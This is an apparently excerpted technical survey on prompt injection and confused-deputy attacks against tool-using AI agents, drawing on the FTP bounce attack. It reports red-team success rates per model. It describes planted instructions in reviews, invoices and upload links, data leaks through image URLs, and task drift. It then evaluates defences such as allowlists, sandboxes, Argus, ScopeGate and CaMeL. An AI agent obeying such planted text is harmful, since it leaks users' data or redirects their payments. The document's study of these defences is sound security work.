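CWE defines an unintended intermediary as a program that doesn't sufficiently preserve the original source of a request, and so appears to be the source itself. Bernstein gives an FTP example in which a client is waiting for a server to connect and deliver a file. An attacker logs in to the same server and has it connect to the client's waiting port first. Even a careful client can't detect the substitution, because the connection does come from the right server.

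TicketOracle's administration service has the same weakness, since it trusts every connection from its own machine. Many other services require a login, but if the agent's tool supplies it automatically, the service still grants access based on who connects. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that the right principal must have authorised the specific action, and that holding a credential isn't enough.

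### The model as an unreliable check

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried to misuse TicketOracle's assistant with seven models in April 2026. In the four kinds of direct attack, an outsider typed requests into the chat to probe a port, read user records, change records, or change records through a page that returns an empty reply. In the indirect attack, the outsider planted an instruction in a concert review, which the assistant read when an innocent user asked about the concert. The researchers tried each attack ten times.

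| Model | Successful direct attacks, out of 40 | Successful planted reviews, out of 10 | Planted reviews with a stricter system prompt, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The application had the same access and the same missing checks in every test, so the differences in results come from the models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused requests that the software would have carried out. An FTP server without the repairs had no comparable way to refuse, so the premise that the program checks only the form of a request is weaker for agents.

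Relying on such refusals would still be risky. The ten attempts at each attack took place in a single conversation, where one refusal may make the next more likely, and Claude's refusals did become shorter and firmer as the attempts went on. An attack could still occasionally succeed, even though none did under these conditions.

The stricter prompt listed the permitted addresses and included an instruction to refuse all others. It stopped every direct attack, but the planted review worked more often on Llama than before. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter prompt made the attack on that model more effective. But they had also rewritten the planted text to counter the new prompt, so the new text may have caused the increase.

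### The attacker is usually a stranger

In a bounce attack, the attacker is the FTP server's own client, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the agent's user is innocent. The attacker in an indirect prompt injection "never interacts with the model directly", according to *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026).

Under the formal condition from Siu and colleagues, an agent counts as a confused deputy only if the user has no right to the target. A bookkeeper who uses an agent may have a right to everything it touches, so a planted instruction often won't meet this condition. They therefore put indirect prompt injection in a separate class.

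Some attackers are the agent's own users, as in the direct attacks on TicketOracle. *The Agent in the Middle* studies only this kind of attacker. A customer who talks a company's assistant into opening an internal page is in almost the same position as the client in a bounce attack.

For planted instructions, CERT/CC's Java applet is a closer match, since the firewall trusts the applet's PORT command for coming from inside. Similarly, a stranger's text can lead a model to write a tool call, and the harness runs the call because it comes from the model. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. On that view, the formal condition should compare the agent's rights with those of the person who wrote the text:

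(author, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

This makes the agent a confused deputy again, but the condition is harder to apply than in FTP. An FTP server can identify the control connection a PORT command arrived on. For an agent, someone has to work out which piece of text led to a tool call, which Siu and colleagues consider an open research problem.

### The agent's confusion about what its principal wants

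According to Lan and colleagues, a confused agent is confused about "what the principal intended". *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) similarly defines an agent acting as a confused deputy: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." If this is right, comparing permissions isn't enough. A bookkeeper has the right to send the accounts to an auditor but might not want to send them today.

An agent that ignored every instruction its principal didn't write would be much less useful. This is a problem for the reply that the confusion is still about who is giving the orders, and that an agent could ignore everyone but its principal. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The recipe's author has no authority over the agent, yet the agent should still follow the instruction to bake at 350°F. Siu and colleagues count outside text as an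 injection only if its author is unauthorised and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task.

Lan and colleagues therefore identify a real difference. A PORT command has one meaning, and an FTP server can carry it out or refuse it without any information about the purpose of the transfer. An agent has to interpret text before it acts. Once the model has written a tool call, the destination is as definite as the six numbers in a PORT command, and the software can check it in the same way, but the call alone doesn't show whether it serves the task.

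### No single address to compare with

An FTP server can compare the address in a PORT command with the client's own address. An agent looking for new suppliers has no similar address to check against, because it may have good reason to connect to websites that neither it nor its principal knew about beforehand.

CWE's advice on SSRF reflects this problem. It recommends an allowlist for a program with a known set of destinations. For a program that has to connect to arbitrary destinations, it suggests a denylist of private and internal addresses, which it rates as moderately effective but says might still be the strongest option available.

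Checking that the requested address matched the client's was enough only for FTP operators who gave up third-party transfers. Other operators needed a list of permitted partners. An agent that fetches prices from three known suppliers can also be limited to a list. How hard an agent is to restrict therefore depends on its job, although a general-purpose agent will be harder to restrict than most FTP servers.

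### Leaking data without gaining reach

Many attacks on agents don't give the attacker access to another machine. In the *Silent Egress* experiment, for example, the harm came from the secrets the agent sent out. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of threats to agents, describes a leak that doesn't need a network tool. The agent's answer includes an image address that contains private data, and the user's software sends that data to the attacker when it automatically loads the image. The survey treats this leak separately from SSRF, in which an agent's tool reaches an internal machine.

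The bounce attack looks closer to SSRF, since attackers usually use it to reach a machine. But FTP could also leak data, which is why Allman and Ostermann recommend that a server check both connections before sending a restricted file.

The premise about reach can therefore cover data as well as machines. Siu and colleagues' matching rule, data isolation, requires every source of the information in a tool call to have permission to send it to the destination. The premise about the receiving machine is no longer needed, because an attacker's server will accept whatever arrives. For the same reason, repairs at the receiving end, such as refusing connections from port 20, can't prevent a leak.

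### Acting without an outside message

An FTP server has no aims, but an agent may pursue its task in ways that nobody suggested, as agents did in the cybersecurity tests. The argument doesn't apply to such cases, because the agent doesn't take its destination from someone else's message.

In a milder example from Siu and colleagues, a cooking assistant that should only order ingredients also adds a frying pan to the shopping cart because the recipe recommends a particular brand. The recipe contains no instruction to buy anything. They call this task drift and classify it separately from prompt injection and confused deputy attacks. FTP's history can't explain why an agent would do this, but a firewall would block a forbidden connection whatever the reason for it.

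### Is SSRF a better comparison?

SSRF is closer than the FTP bounce attack to what an agent's download tool does. Both SSRF and the tool use web addresses, may follow redirects, and can return the target's reply. CWE rates SSRF as "often prevalent" in AI software, and one of its examples is a flaw in which a prompt injection could make a service fetch data from any address.

Lan and colleagues regard SSRF through a language model as more powerful than the usual kind because the planted text can be ordinary language. In the TicketOracle tests, however, the attacker always supplied the full address and the model only relayed it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the model usually gives attackers another way to reach an existing flaw rather than creating a new one.

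Most of the objections to the FTP comparison also apply to a comparison with SSRF. A web server that fetches an address supplied by a visitor has no aims and doesn't have to interpret the visitor's intentions, and the visitor is usually the attacker.

SSRF is the better guide to finding flaws in an agent's tools. FTP is more useful when an agent tells another service where to connect or gives it a return address. In those cases, as in FTP, the protocol allows a third machine's address, and there are good reasons to supply one. FTP's history also shows that a simple fix can block legitimate uses.

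### Four invented cases

**Following a link.** A bookkeeper asks an agent to summarise a supplier's news page, and the agent opens a link on it to a page with the new delivery terms. The supplier chose the destination, but the agent isn't a confused deputy, because anyone can open that page and reading it helps with the summary. If the link led to the bookkeeper's internal payroll server, opening it would resemble a bounce attack, as in Aider's case.

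The bookkeeper asks the agent to send the quarterly report to the firm's auditor at an address the bookkeeper supplies. This request is legitimate, like a third-party FTP transfer between two servers that the user is allowed to use. The connection to the auditor's server doesn't show that the request is legitimate, because it would look the same if a planted instruction had caused it. A rule against sending anything to outside recipients would prevent a leak, but it would also block this report.

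The agent requests a price list from a supplier's server, which redirects it to a machine inside the bookkeeper's firm. The agent's software follows the redirect. If the software checks only the form of the new address and the internal machine trusts local connections, all four premises are true.

This case is the closest to the bounce attack, because the model doesn't choose the new destination or need to interpret any text. CWE lists a real flaw of this kind in a framework for building language-model applications. Here the server names an address and the client connects to it, which is the reverse of the bounce attack. But that can also happen in FTP's passive mode, and Bernstein wrote that his warnings also apply to "clients talking to untrustworthy servers".

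The bookkeeper asks the agent to back up the firm's financial records with a storage company that the firm uses. An invoice contains a planted instruction with an upload link for a stranger's account at the same company, and the agent uses that link. The upload passes a check of the host because the host is on the allowlist, and the stranger gets the records.

FTP's address checks had a similar limit, since an address identifies a computer but not the person using it. Bernstein warned that the checks don't always work, because the attacker and the client may be using the same multi-user computer.

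Siu and colleagues discuss a comparable case in which a recipe website tells an agent which payment card to use. They consider this a violation because only the user should choose the card, even though paying for the ingredients serves the task. But their formula for source authorisation accepts any outside instruction that leads to an action serving the task, so it would accept the website's instruction. It might also allow the upload, since the bookkeeper asked for a backup. Their data isolation rule could stop the upload, but only if its permissions distinguish between accounts on the same host.

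## Limiting the destinations an agent can reach

Software outside the model can refuse a connection no matter what text the model has read, as the allowlist did in the *Silent Egress* experiment. Such rules work better for an agent that needs a few known hosts than for one that needs the open web, and they don't control which data leaves over a permitted connection.

### From a web address to a connection

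Suppose the bookkeeper's agent asks to download a price list from supplier.example. The software around the model can run a series of checks before and during the download:

1. Start from a rule that refuses every destination.
2. Look for the host name, supplier.example, on an allowlist.
3. Check the port and the type of request. A price list needs only port 443, which encrypted web traffic normally uses, and a GET request, which asks for a page or file.
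4. Look up the host name to find its IP address.
5. Refuse if that IP address belongs to the agent's own machine or to a private network.
6. Connect to the IP address that passed the check, without looking up the name again.
7. If the site answers with a redirect, return to step 2 with the new web address.

Steps 2 and 5 are both necessary because the allowlist contains domain names, but machines connect to IP addresses. A domain's owner decides which address its name leads to, so a harmless-looking public name can lead to an internal machine.

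The owner can also change the IP address between the check and the connection, which is why step 6 is needed. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the manual for its coding agent Codex, says that looking up a name and checking the result reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. To do that, the software would have to connect to the same address it checked. OpenAI advises operators who expect hostile name look-ups to add limits at a lower level too.

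Most of the checks resemble an FTP repair:

| Check | What it stops | Closest FTP repair |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse by default | connections that nobody approved | refusing third-party transfers unless the operator allows them |
| Host allowlist | connections to a stranger's server | the operator's list of partner sites |
| Ports and request types | use of other services on a permitted host, and some uploads | refusing ports below 1024 |
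| No private or local addresses | access to internal machines through a public name | a firewall between the FTP server and internal machines |
| Connect to the checked address | a switch to another machine after the check | none, since a PORT command already contains a number |
| Repeat at every redirect | a permitted site sending the agent elsewhere | checking both connections before sending a restricted file |

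Allman and Ostermann proposed blocking the low ports and leaving the rest open, but an agent's software can block all ports except one or two.

A simpler way to deal with redirects is to turn them off. Cornucopia's *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* repeats this advice from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on web security. With redirects off, the agent also can't follow harmless ones, for example when the supplier has moved its price list to a new page.

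### Where to enforce the checks

A developer can build the checks into the tool that makes the connection. The tool has the full web address, so it can run every check. But each tool then needs its own copy of the rules, and an error in one copy leaves that tool unprotected. Many agents can also run shell commands, which start other programs that don't go through the tool.

A proxy can apply one list of destinations to many programs. It can read the host name, but normally not the rest of an encrypted request. Operators can have the proxy decrypt the traffic, but it can then read everything the agent sends through it.

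A proxy controls only the traffic that passes through it. A sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system places on a program, can block traffic that takes other routes. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both. According to its manual, the sandbox on Linux runs each command in a separate network whose only outside connection is through the proxy. As a result, programs that can't use a proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect even to permitted hosts.

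The checks can also go in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program has to make a system call, a request to the kernel, to open a file or a connection, so a check on system calls covers every program the agent starts. But the kernel works with IP addresses and running programs, so other software has to determine which host name and task a connection belongs to.

These local checks don't control connections that another company's server makes. If the agent calls a remote tool, the agent's operator can block or permit the call, but the remote server's operator decides where that server may connect next. The agent is in the same position as the client in an FTP bounce attack, and the fix has to happen on the server.

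*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises against relying only on detecting prompt injection. It also recommends limits enforced outside the model's reasoning, because text in the model's context can't override them.

### Confining MCP servers

MCP servers that run on a user's own computer often have all of that user's permissions. *Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentBound, a system built to restrict these servers.

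Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access it needs. The researchers modeled the possible permissions on Android's. One is general network access, which appeared in 83% of the manifests they generated for 296 popular servers. When a server starts, the user narrows this permission to particular addresses.

AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules. It looks up the permitted host names, adds their IP addresses to the container's firewall, and blocks all other traffic. It looks up the addresses only at the start, so the server would presumably lose access to a service that later moved to a new IP address.

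A malicious server written to test AgentBound could steal a private login key when AgentBound wasn't used. When AgentBound blocked only network access, the server read the key but couldn't send it anywhere. When AgentBound also restricted file access, the server couldn't read the key. AgentBound also stopped two servers, taken from a public collection, that secretly switched to a different host.

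Bühler and colleagues report that AgentBound prevented all nine attacks aimed at the user's files, network or system. That count excludes an attack in which the description of a time-telling tool contained an instruction to change the recipient of a cryptocurrency transfer. AgentBound did not block the transfer because it still went through a permitted service.

The limits also depend on an accurate manifest. Language models wrote the manifests, and the researchers asked the developers of 96 servers to review them. About three-quarters never replied. The reported accuracy of 80.9% matches a count in which developers accepted 17 manifests and rejected 4, excluding 4 still under discussion.

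The researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated ones matched them on 787 of 816 permissions (96%). Of the 29 errors, 23 were missing permissions, which would more likely break a server than expose the user. But the developers reviewed only the general permissions, so their answers don't show whether anyone would choose the right hosts.

AgentBound added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup time, depending on the server and computer. After that, it added less than a millisecond to an average operation. The researchers didn't measure how often agents could still complete ordinary tasks.

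### Checking system calls against the user's request

A monitor called Argus takes many of its permissions from the user's own words. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, from November 2026, describes how it works:

1. Argus captures the task that the user typed. A language model lists the files and hosts named in it, and Argus discards any that don't appear there word for word.
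2. The operator adds hosts that many tasks need, such as a site for downloading software packages.
3. When a program started by the agent tries to send data over the network, the kernel holds the operation while Argus checks the destination. It does the same for deletions of existing files and changes outside the agent's working folder.
4. If no permission matches, a second language model judges whether the operation fits the task. Argus allows it only if that model approves with a confidence of at least 0.7.
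5. If Argus refuses, it ends the program responsible, and the agent can look for another way to finish the task. After ten interventions, Argus ends the whole session.

In step 1, Argus accepts only the user's text, so a web page can't add a permission. The second model's judgement in step 4 is less reliable, because the details it receives may include words an attacker chose.

Argus also tracks sensitive data. Once a program has read a file of login credentials, for example, it can no longer send data to a destination just because the operator's allowlist includes it. The destination must also appear in the user's request or be approved by the second model.

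The researchers tested Argus with four models that ran real commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. The table leaves out 15 scenarios in which the attacker tried and failed to disable Argus.

| Model | Successful attacks without Argus, out of 111 | Successful attacks with Argus, out of 111 | Harmless tasks with a false alarm, out of 43 |
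|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 108 (97%) | 49 (44%) | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 (56%) | 31 (28%) | 2 (5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 (8%) | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 (57%) | 41 (37%) | 12 (28%) |

These counts come from the paper's results for each type of attack. The paper's overall rate for GPT-5.1 with Argus is lower, at 38.9%, because it includes the 15 failed attempts to disable the monitor. The overall rate without Argus excludes those attempts.

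Argus helped every model, but it was weakest against instructions planted in web pages, files and search results. For every model except Opus 4.7, more than half of those attacks still succeeded. The attacks use the same file reads and web requests as ordinary work, so Argus has to rely more on the second model's judgement. This similarity also causes false alarms. With GLM-5.2, Argus raised one on each of the five harmless web tasks.

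The researchers also compared Argus with defences at other levels, using GPT-5.1 as the model. More than 96% of attacks still succeeded when the defence was to mark untrusted text or to tell the model to ignore instructions in it. CaMeL, which controls tool calls inside the agent's own software, stopped 54.8% of attacks, and Argus stopped 61.1%. The agent completed its task in 77.0% of runs with CaMeL and 98.2% with Argus.

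Across the four models, task completion fell by at most 1.6 percentage points with Argus. One passage in the paper describes these figures as results from attack runs and another describes them as results from harmless runs, so the small drop may not reflect how much Argus affects ordinary work.

Argus took about 21 milliseconds to attach to an agent. The paper doesn't report how long each held operation is delayed, though some have to wait for a language model's response. Argus runs only on Linux, and it can't link the actions of agents that run as separate programs.

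### Defaults in two coding agents

Claude Code's sandbox was off by default in October 2026. When a user turns it on, the list of permitted domains is empty, and in the ordinary interactive mode the user must approve each new domain. An organisation can set it to refuse unlisted hosts without asking the user.

The proxy also refuses to connect to a permitted domain name if it resolves only to local addresses, such as the one where a cloud computer gets its credentials. Versions before 2.1.284 connected to a permitted name regardless of the address it resolved to. The proxy still allows permitted names that resolve to private network addresses, which lets staff use internal sites.

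Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its web tools follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. Anthropic suggests running the whole program in a container or similar enclosure to put everything behind one boundary. If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it unless the user has configured Claude Code to stop instead.

The manual says the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary". Given how much runs outside it, this is more accurate than the claim in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated".

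Network access in Codex was off by default in May 2026. A user who turned it on for commands on their own computer got unrestricted access unless they also turned on a separate proxy. With both on, Codex allowed connections only to outside hosts the user had listed. It also blocked private and local addresses, even when the host's name was on the list, unless the user made an explicit exception.

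When Codex runs a task in OpenAI's cloud, setup scripts first use the internet to install software, and can use any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent starts work offline by default. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how users can give the agent access to chosen domains, a preset list of about 70 domains for software development, or the whole internet. Users can also restrict the agent to GET and two similar types of request, which blocks ordinary uploads.

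Another coding agent, GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, has internet access by default, but behind a firewall. GitHub says the firewall helps manage the risk of leaks caused by malicious instructions or surprising behaviour by the agent.

### What a list of hosts leaves open

A permitted host may forward requests or messages for its users. The agent's firewall then controls only the connection to that host, and checking redirects doesn't help, because the host makes the next connection itself. The agent's operator has to rely on the host's owner to limit where it connects, much as the targets of bounce attacks relied on the owners of FTP servers.

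Many people can also have accounts on one host, as in the earlier backup example. Anthropic warns that allowing broad domains can let data leave. A narrower rule would have to check the account as well as the host, using the values in the tool call.

A list of permitted hosts also does not control which files the agent sends to them. If the bookkeeper permits connections to the auditor's server, the agent can send the payroll there as well as the quarterly report. Blocking uploads reduces the risk but does not remove it, because the web address in a GET request can contain data.

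An agent that looks for new suppliers can't work from a list of approved websites. The software could ask the user to approve each website, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that some users click through such requests, which creates only an illusion of oversight.

Without an allowlist, the main remaining check is to refuse private and local addresses. This protects internal machines but still lets the agent send data to any public server. OWASP advises against relying on lists of forbidden destinations, but CWE accepts them for programs that must be able to connect anywhere. The two positions are compatible if the program has nothing valuable to leak.

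Developers can also reduce the need for live connections. By default, Codex's search tool returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, so the agent doesn't fetch the pages themselves. The index may still contain planted text, and OpenAI advises treating the results as untrusted. Other developers stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already in a public index. Such an index wouldn't include an address that an attacker has just made up to carry stolen data.

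A more general proposal is to divide the work so that no agent has all three parts of what the Forum describes as a "lethal trifecta" at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside.

The bookkeeper could use one profile for browsing, with access to the open web but no accounts or saved logins. Some developers already offer a "logged out" mode for this purpose. A second profile could open the firm's accounts but connect only to the auditor and the storage company. An instruction planted on a supplier's page would then reach an agent that has no financial records to send.

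The browsing agent's notes might still contain the planted instruction. The second agent's short allowlist limits where it can send the records, but if it reads the notes, it could still follow the instruction and change the records. To prevent a leak entirely, that agent would need to work offline whenever it handles the notes.

Some jobs are hard to divide this way. An email assistant reads messages from strangers, has access to a private inbox and sends replies. The Forum suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, giving the assistant access to only part of the inbox, or letting it send only to approved recipients. If it could send only to approved recipients, the assistant couldn't answer a new customer until someone had approved the address.

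## Checking each call against the task

An agent can use a tool that its operator gave it, connect to a host on the allowlist and still do something its principal never wanted. Per-call authorisation checks, before each tool call runs, whether the agent may make that call with those argument values. Several common toolkits for building agents leave this check to the developer. In tests, adding the check stops most attacks, but agents usually complete fewer tasks.

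### Having a tool is not permission for every call

A developer who gives an agent a payment tool has decided that it can make payments, but not yet whom it may pay or how much. The 1985 FTP standard left a similar gap because a well-formed PORT command could name a machine the user had no right to reach.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) looked for this gap in the public code of three toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent sees. Mellafe Zuvic calls this capability gating, a sense of "capability" unrelated to Hardy's unforgeable references. By default, none of the three refuses a call because its argument values violate a policy.

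LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by the name the model wrote, usually check that the arguments have the right types, and run the tool. A developer can add a step where a person approves the call. LlamaIndex also checks that the tool exists and then passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer limit the kinds of action the model can take and what the access key permits, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount or customer the model supplies. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote servers, which may check more.

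An attacker's account number has the same form as the right one, so a type check can't tell them apart. To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic built a mock shop in LangChain and supplied a tool call that redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain ran the call. He doesn't describe this as a vulnerability, because LangChain is designed to leave authorisation to whoever builds the application.

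The missing check matters only if models make such calls. Mellafe Zuvic summarises his own tests of 27 models, in which planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at an average rate of 0.603 and the 15 flagship models at 0.189, though he gives no confidence intervals for these averages. Individual models varied widely. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air attempted the action every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did, and some flagship models had high rates.

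The wording of the planted text made a large difference. In a separate comparison, GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of cases when the text was crude and in every case when the text fitted the task. The test software prevented these attempts from having any real effect.

### A five-stage check

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a program between the model and its tools. No language model takes part in its decisions. For each proposed call it goes through five stages:

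1. **Scope.** It refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list.
2. **Authorisation.** It compares restricted arguments, such as an account number, with the values the operator has approved.
3. **Money.** The amount has to be a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, a call that changes something needs a key from a trusted source, which helps to prevent the same payment from going out twice.
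5. **Default deny.** Only a call that has passed every stage runs, and any error counts as a refusal.

ScopeGate refused the payout call that LangChain had run, because the attacker's account wasn't on the approved list. It also refused all 48 calls in a fixed set of attacks, which included altered tool names, wrong data types and odd amounts. Writing that set exposed an error in an earlier version of ScopeGate, which had accepted an amount that wasn't a real number.

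Another language model, GLM-5.2, then made 40 attempts to get a call past ScopeGate, and received the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls and allowed two harmless ones. The other nine attempts were malformed.

ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls, but this sample is too small to show that it rarely refuses such calls. A gate that refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still allow ten in a row about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). The payments were mocked up, and one person designed the control, the attacks and the measurements. The results for forbidden calls are easier to trust than those for legitimate ones, because the check is simple and the code is public.

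A fixed list of approved values also can't show which value belongs to the current task. If the policy lists forty suppliers, a planted instruction can switch a payment from one to another. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, found failures like this in their own system, which executes only the exact request that a policy engine has approved. They tested it on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. Four of 629 attacks succeeded, all through actions the policy allowed, and in most of them the attacker chose the recipient.

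### Who writes the policy

A planted instruction can change the account number in a model's tool call, but ScopeGate compares that number with a list the instruction can't change. If the model wrote its own list, the same instruction could add the attacker's account, and the call would pass. Mellafe Zuvic therefore argues that no part of a policy, even one prepared in advance, may come from any model's output. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for writing such policies, also bars the agent from changing the policy or issuing approvals, though its monitor can enforce only the rules that someone has written down.

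A rule this strict requires a person to anticipate what each task will need. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) relaxes it by having a separate language model turn the user's request into permits for particular tool calls. That model sees only the request and tool descriptions that the operator has reviewed, so an attacker's web page can't influence the permits. The model can still make mistakes, and a hidden flaw in it could affect the permits.

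The initial permits often omit a step that turns out to be necessary. ToolFence then uses another isolated model to decide whether to grant an extra permit. When Li and colleagues removed this option, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, while the attack success rate hardly changed. But an attacker can exploit the option by spreading instructions over several records, which can make a harmful step look necessary to the reviewing model.

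### One destination instead of an address field

An agent's download or upload tool normally has a field where the model can write any address. The operator can replace that field with a capability for one destination, following Hardy's idea of passing the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of its name. A capability of this kind could work as follows:

1. When the bookkeeper assigns a task, trusted software records one permitted destination, along with the operation, the account, the number of uses and an expiry time.
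2. It gives the agent an unguessable reference to this record, valid only in the current session.
3. The model writes a tool call with the reference in place of an address.
4. A gateway checks that the reference is genuine, unexpired and unused.
5. The gateway fills in the address and any login, makes the connection and marks the reference as used.

If planted text names a stranger's server, the model has no way to include the address in its call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a version of this design in which the operator fixes the destination when registering the tool, so an address in the model's call can't affect the decision. *CapSeal* (2026) treats passwords similarly. The agent can use a credential through a capability tied to its session, but it can't leak the credential because it never sees it.

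ToolFence keeps the address field and ties its permitted value to the task. If a user asks for one payment of $100 to BillPay, ToolFence creates a single-use permit for that recipient and amount. A call with a different recipient fails, as does an exact repeat. In a test with the model Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time with ToolFence. Removing only the argument checks raised the rate to 24.0%.

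Li and colleagues also measured how much each part of a permit contributes. They collected calls from simulated banking tasks, labelled them as legitimate or unauthorised, and made the permits more specific one step at a time.

| What the permit fixes | Unauthorised calls that passed |
|---|---|
| The tool | 89.3% |
| The tool and the source of its values | 84.5% |
| The above and the stage of the task | 45.2% |
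| The above and the number of uses | 6.0% |

Every legitimate call passed at each level. The researchers had added many calls that came at the wrong stage or reused a spent permit, so the last two drops partly reflect the mix of attacks. All the unauthorised calls that still passed came from one task, in which the user's own request identified the attacker's account as a new landlord's. ToolFence treats the user's request as trusted, so it allowed these calls.

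*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses signed tokens to authorize tool calls. The model still writes the arguments, but it also states a purpose for the call. A policy engine checks the purpose against a list, confirms that the agent has taken any required earlier steps, and checks that sensitive arguments are supported by trusted material. If all the checks pass, the engine issues a short-lived token, which a gateway verifies before the tool runs. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

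With AGENTCAP, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 45.6% to 5.1% for GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero for GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence. Some of the attacks that still succeeded on GPT-4o used tool arguments that the policy hadn't marked as sensitive. Others were only meant to produce a misleading answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

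AGENTCAP also keeps a trust score for each agent, which may make it fragile. The score starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7. A normal outcome closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. With the default settings, one refusal would lower the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent would need 79 normal outcomes before it could make payments again. Three refusals in a row shut the agent out. An attacker who can provoke refusals could use this to stop legitimate work.

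Capabilities offer less protection when an agent holds several at once. An agent with one capability for the auditor and another for the storage company can still pick the wrong one, as in Leslie's example of a program that keeps its capabilities in a table. The software therefore has to give the agent only the capabilities that the current task needs. If the task is to look for new suppliers, someone has to create new capabilities as the agent finds them, which again raises the question of who approves them.

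### Tracking what influenced an argument

The same argument to a call can be harmless or dangerous depending on where it came from. *ActGov* (2026) gives the example of a value that is fine when the user supplies it but malicious when it comes from an untrusted email. Input tracking records the origin of each value and uses it to decide whether a call may run.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, from 2025, which Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe and extend. Suppose the bookkeeper asks an agent to email Anna the total from a supplier's invoice:

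1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the invoice, extracts the total, looks up Anna in the address book and sends the email.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the invoice and stores it under a variable name. The planning model never sees the contents.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the invoice and returns the total.
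4. The interpreter tags each value with its origin and with who may read it. The total has a tag for the invoice, and Anna's address has one for the address book.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. The policy might refuse any recipient whose address came from an invoice.

An instruction in the invoice to send the payroll to a stranger can't add a step, because the planning model has already written the program. It could still make the quarantined model return a false total. Outside data can also determine which of the program's existing branches runs.

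CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities too, but Li and colleagues point out that the word means something different in their own work. A ToolFence capability permits a specific action, while a CaMeL capability is a data label that a policy checks before an action.

CaMeL can make an agent considerably less useful. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before any output exists, so it needs an exact description of the format, and it can't revise its plan when a document contains something unexpected. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on professional tasks that several agents carried out together. With CaMeL, task completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They switched off CaMeL's data policies for these tests, so an agent with strict policies might complete even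 fewer tasks.

Stronger models also resisted more of the attacks without CaMeL. In the same researchers' security tests, attacks on undefended agents succeeded 36.1% of the time with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Fable 5 and never with GPT-5.5. With CaMeL, the success rate was 0.5% or less for every model. CaMeL added little protection for the newest models on these attacks, but the researchers warn that adaptive attackers have succeeded against every frontier model in large tests. They also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when one agent passes text to another.

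Li and colleagues report a similar drop in completed tasks for a single agent, which ran on the model Qwen3-max. It completed 66.3% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with no defense, 43.1% under CaMeL and 64.3% under ToolFence, which is their own system. It took 12.95 times as long under CaMeL as it did undefended, and 1.63 times as long under ToolFence. Li and colleagues were comparing a rival system with their own, but the drop they report for CaMeL is close to the average that Peters-Gill and colleagues found.

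CaMeL stopped every AgentDojo attack in those tests but not every attack elsewhere. With Qwen3-max, 12.3% of attacks that hid instructions in tool descriptions succeeded against CaMeL. Tool descriptions are a plausible weak point because the planning model treats them as trusted.

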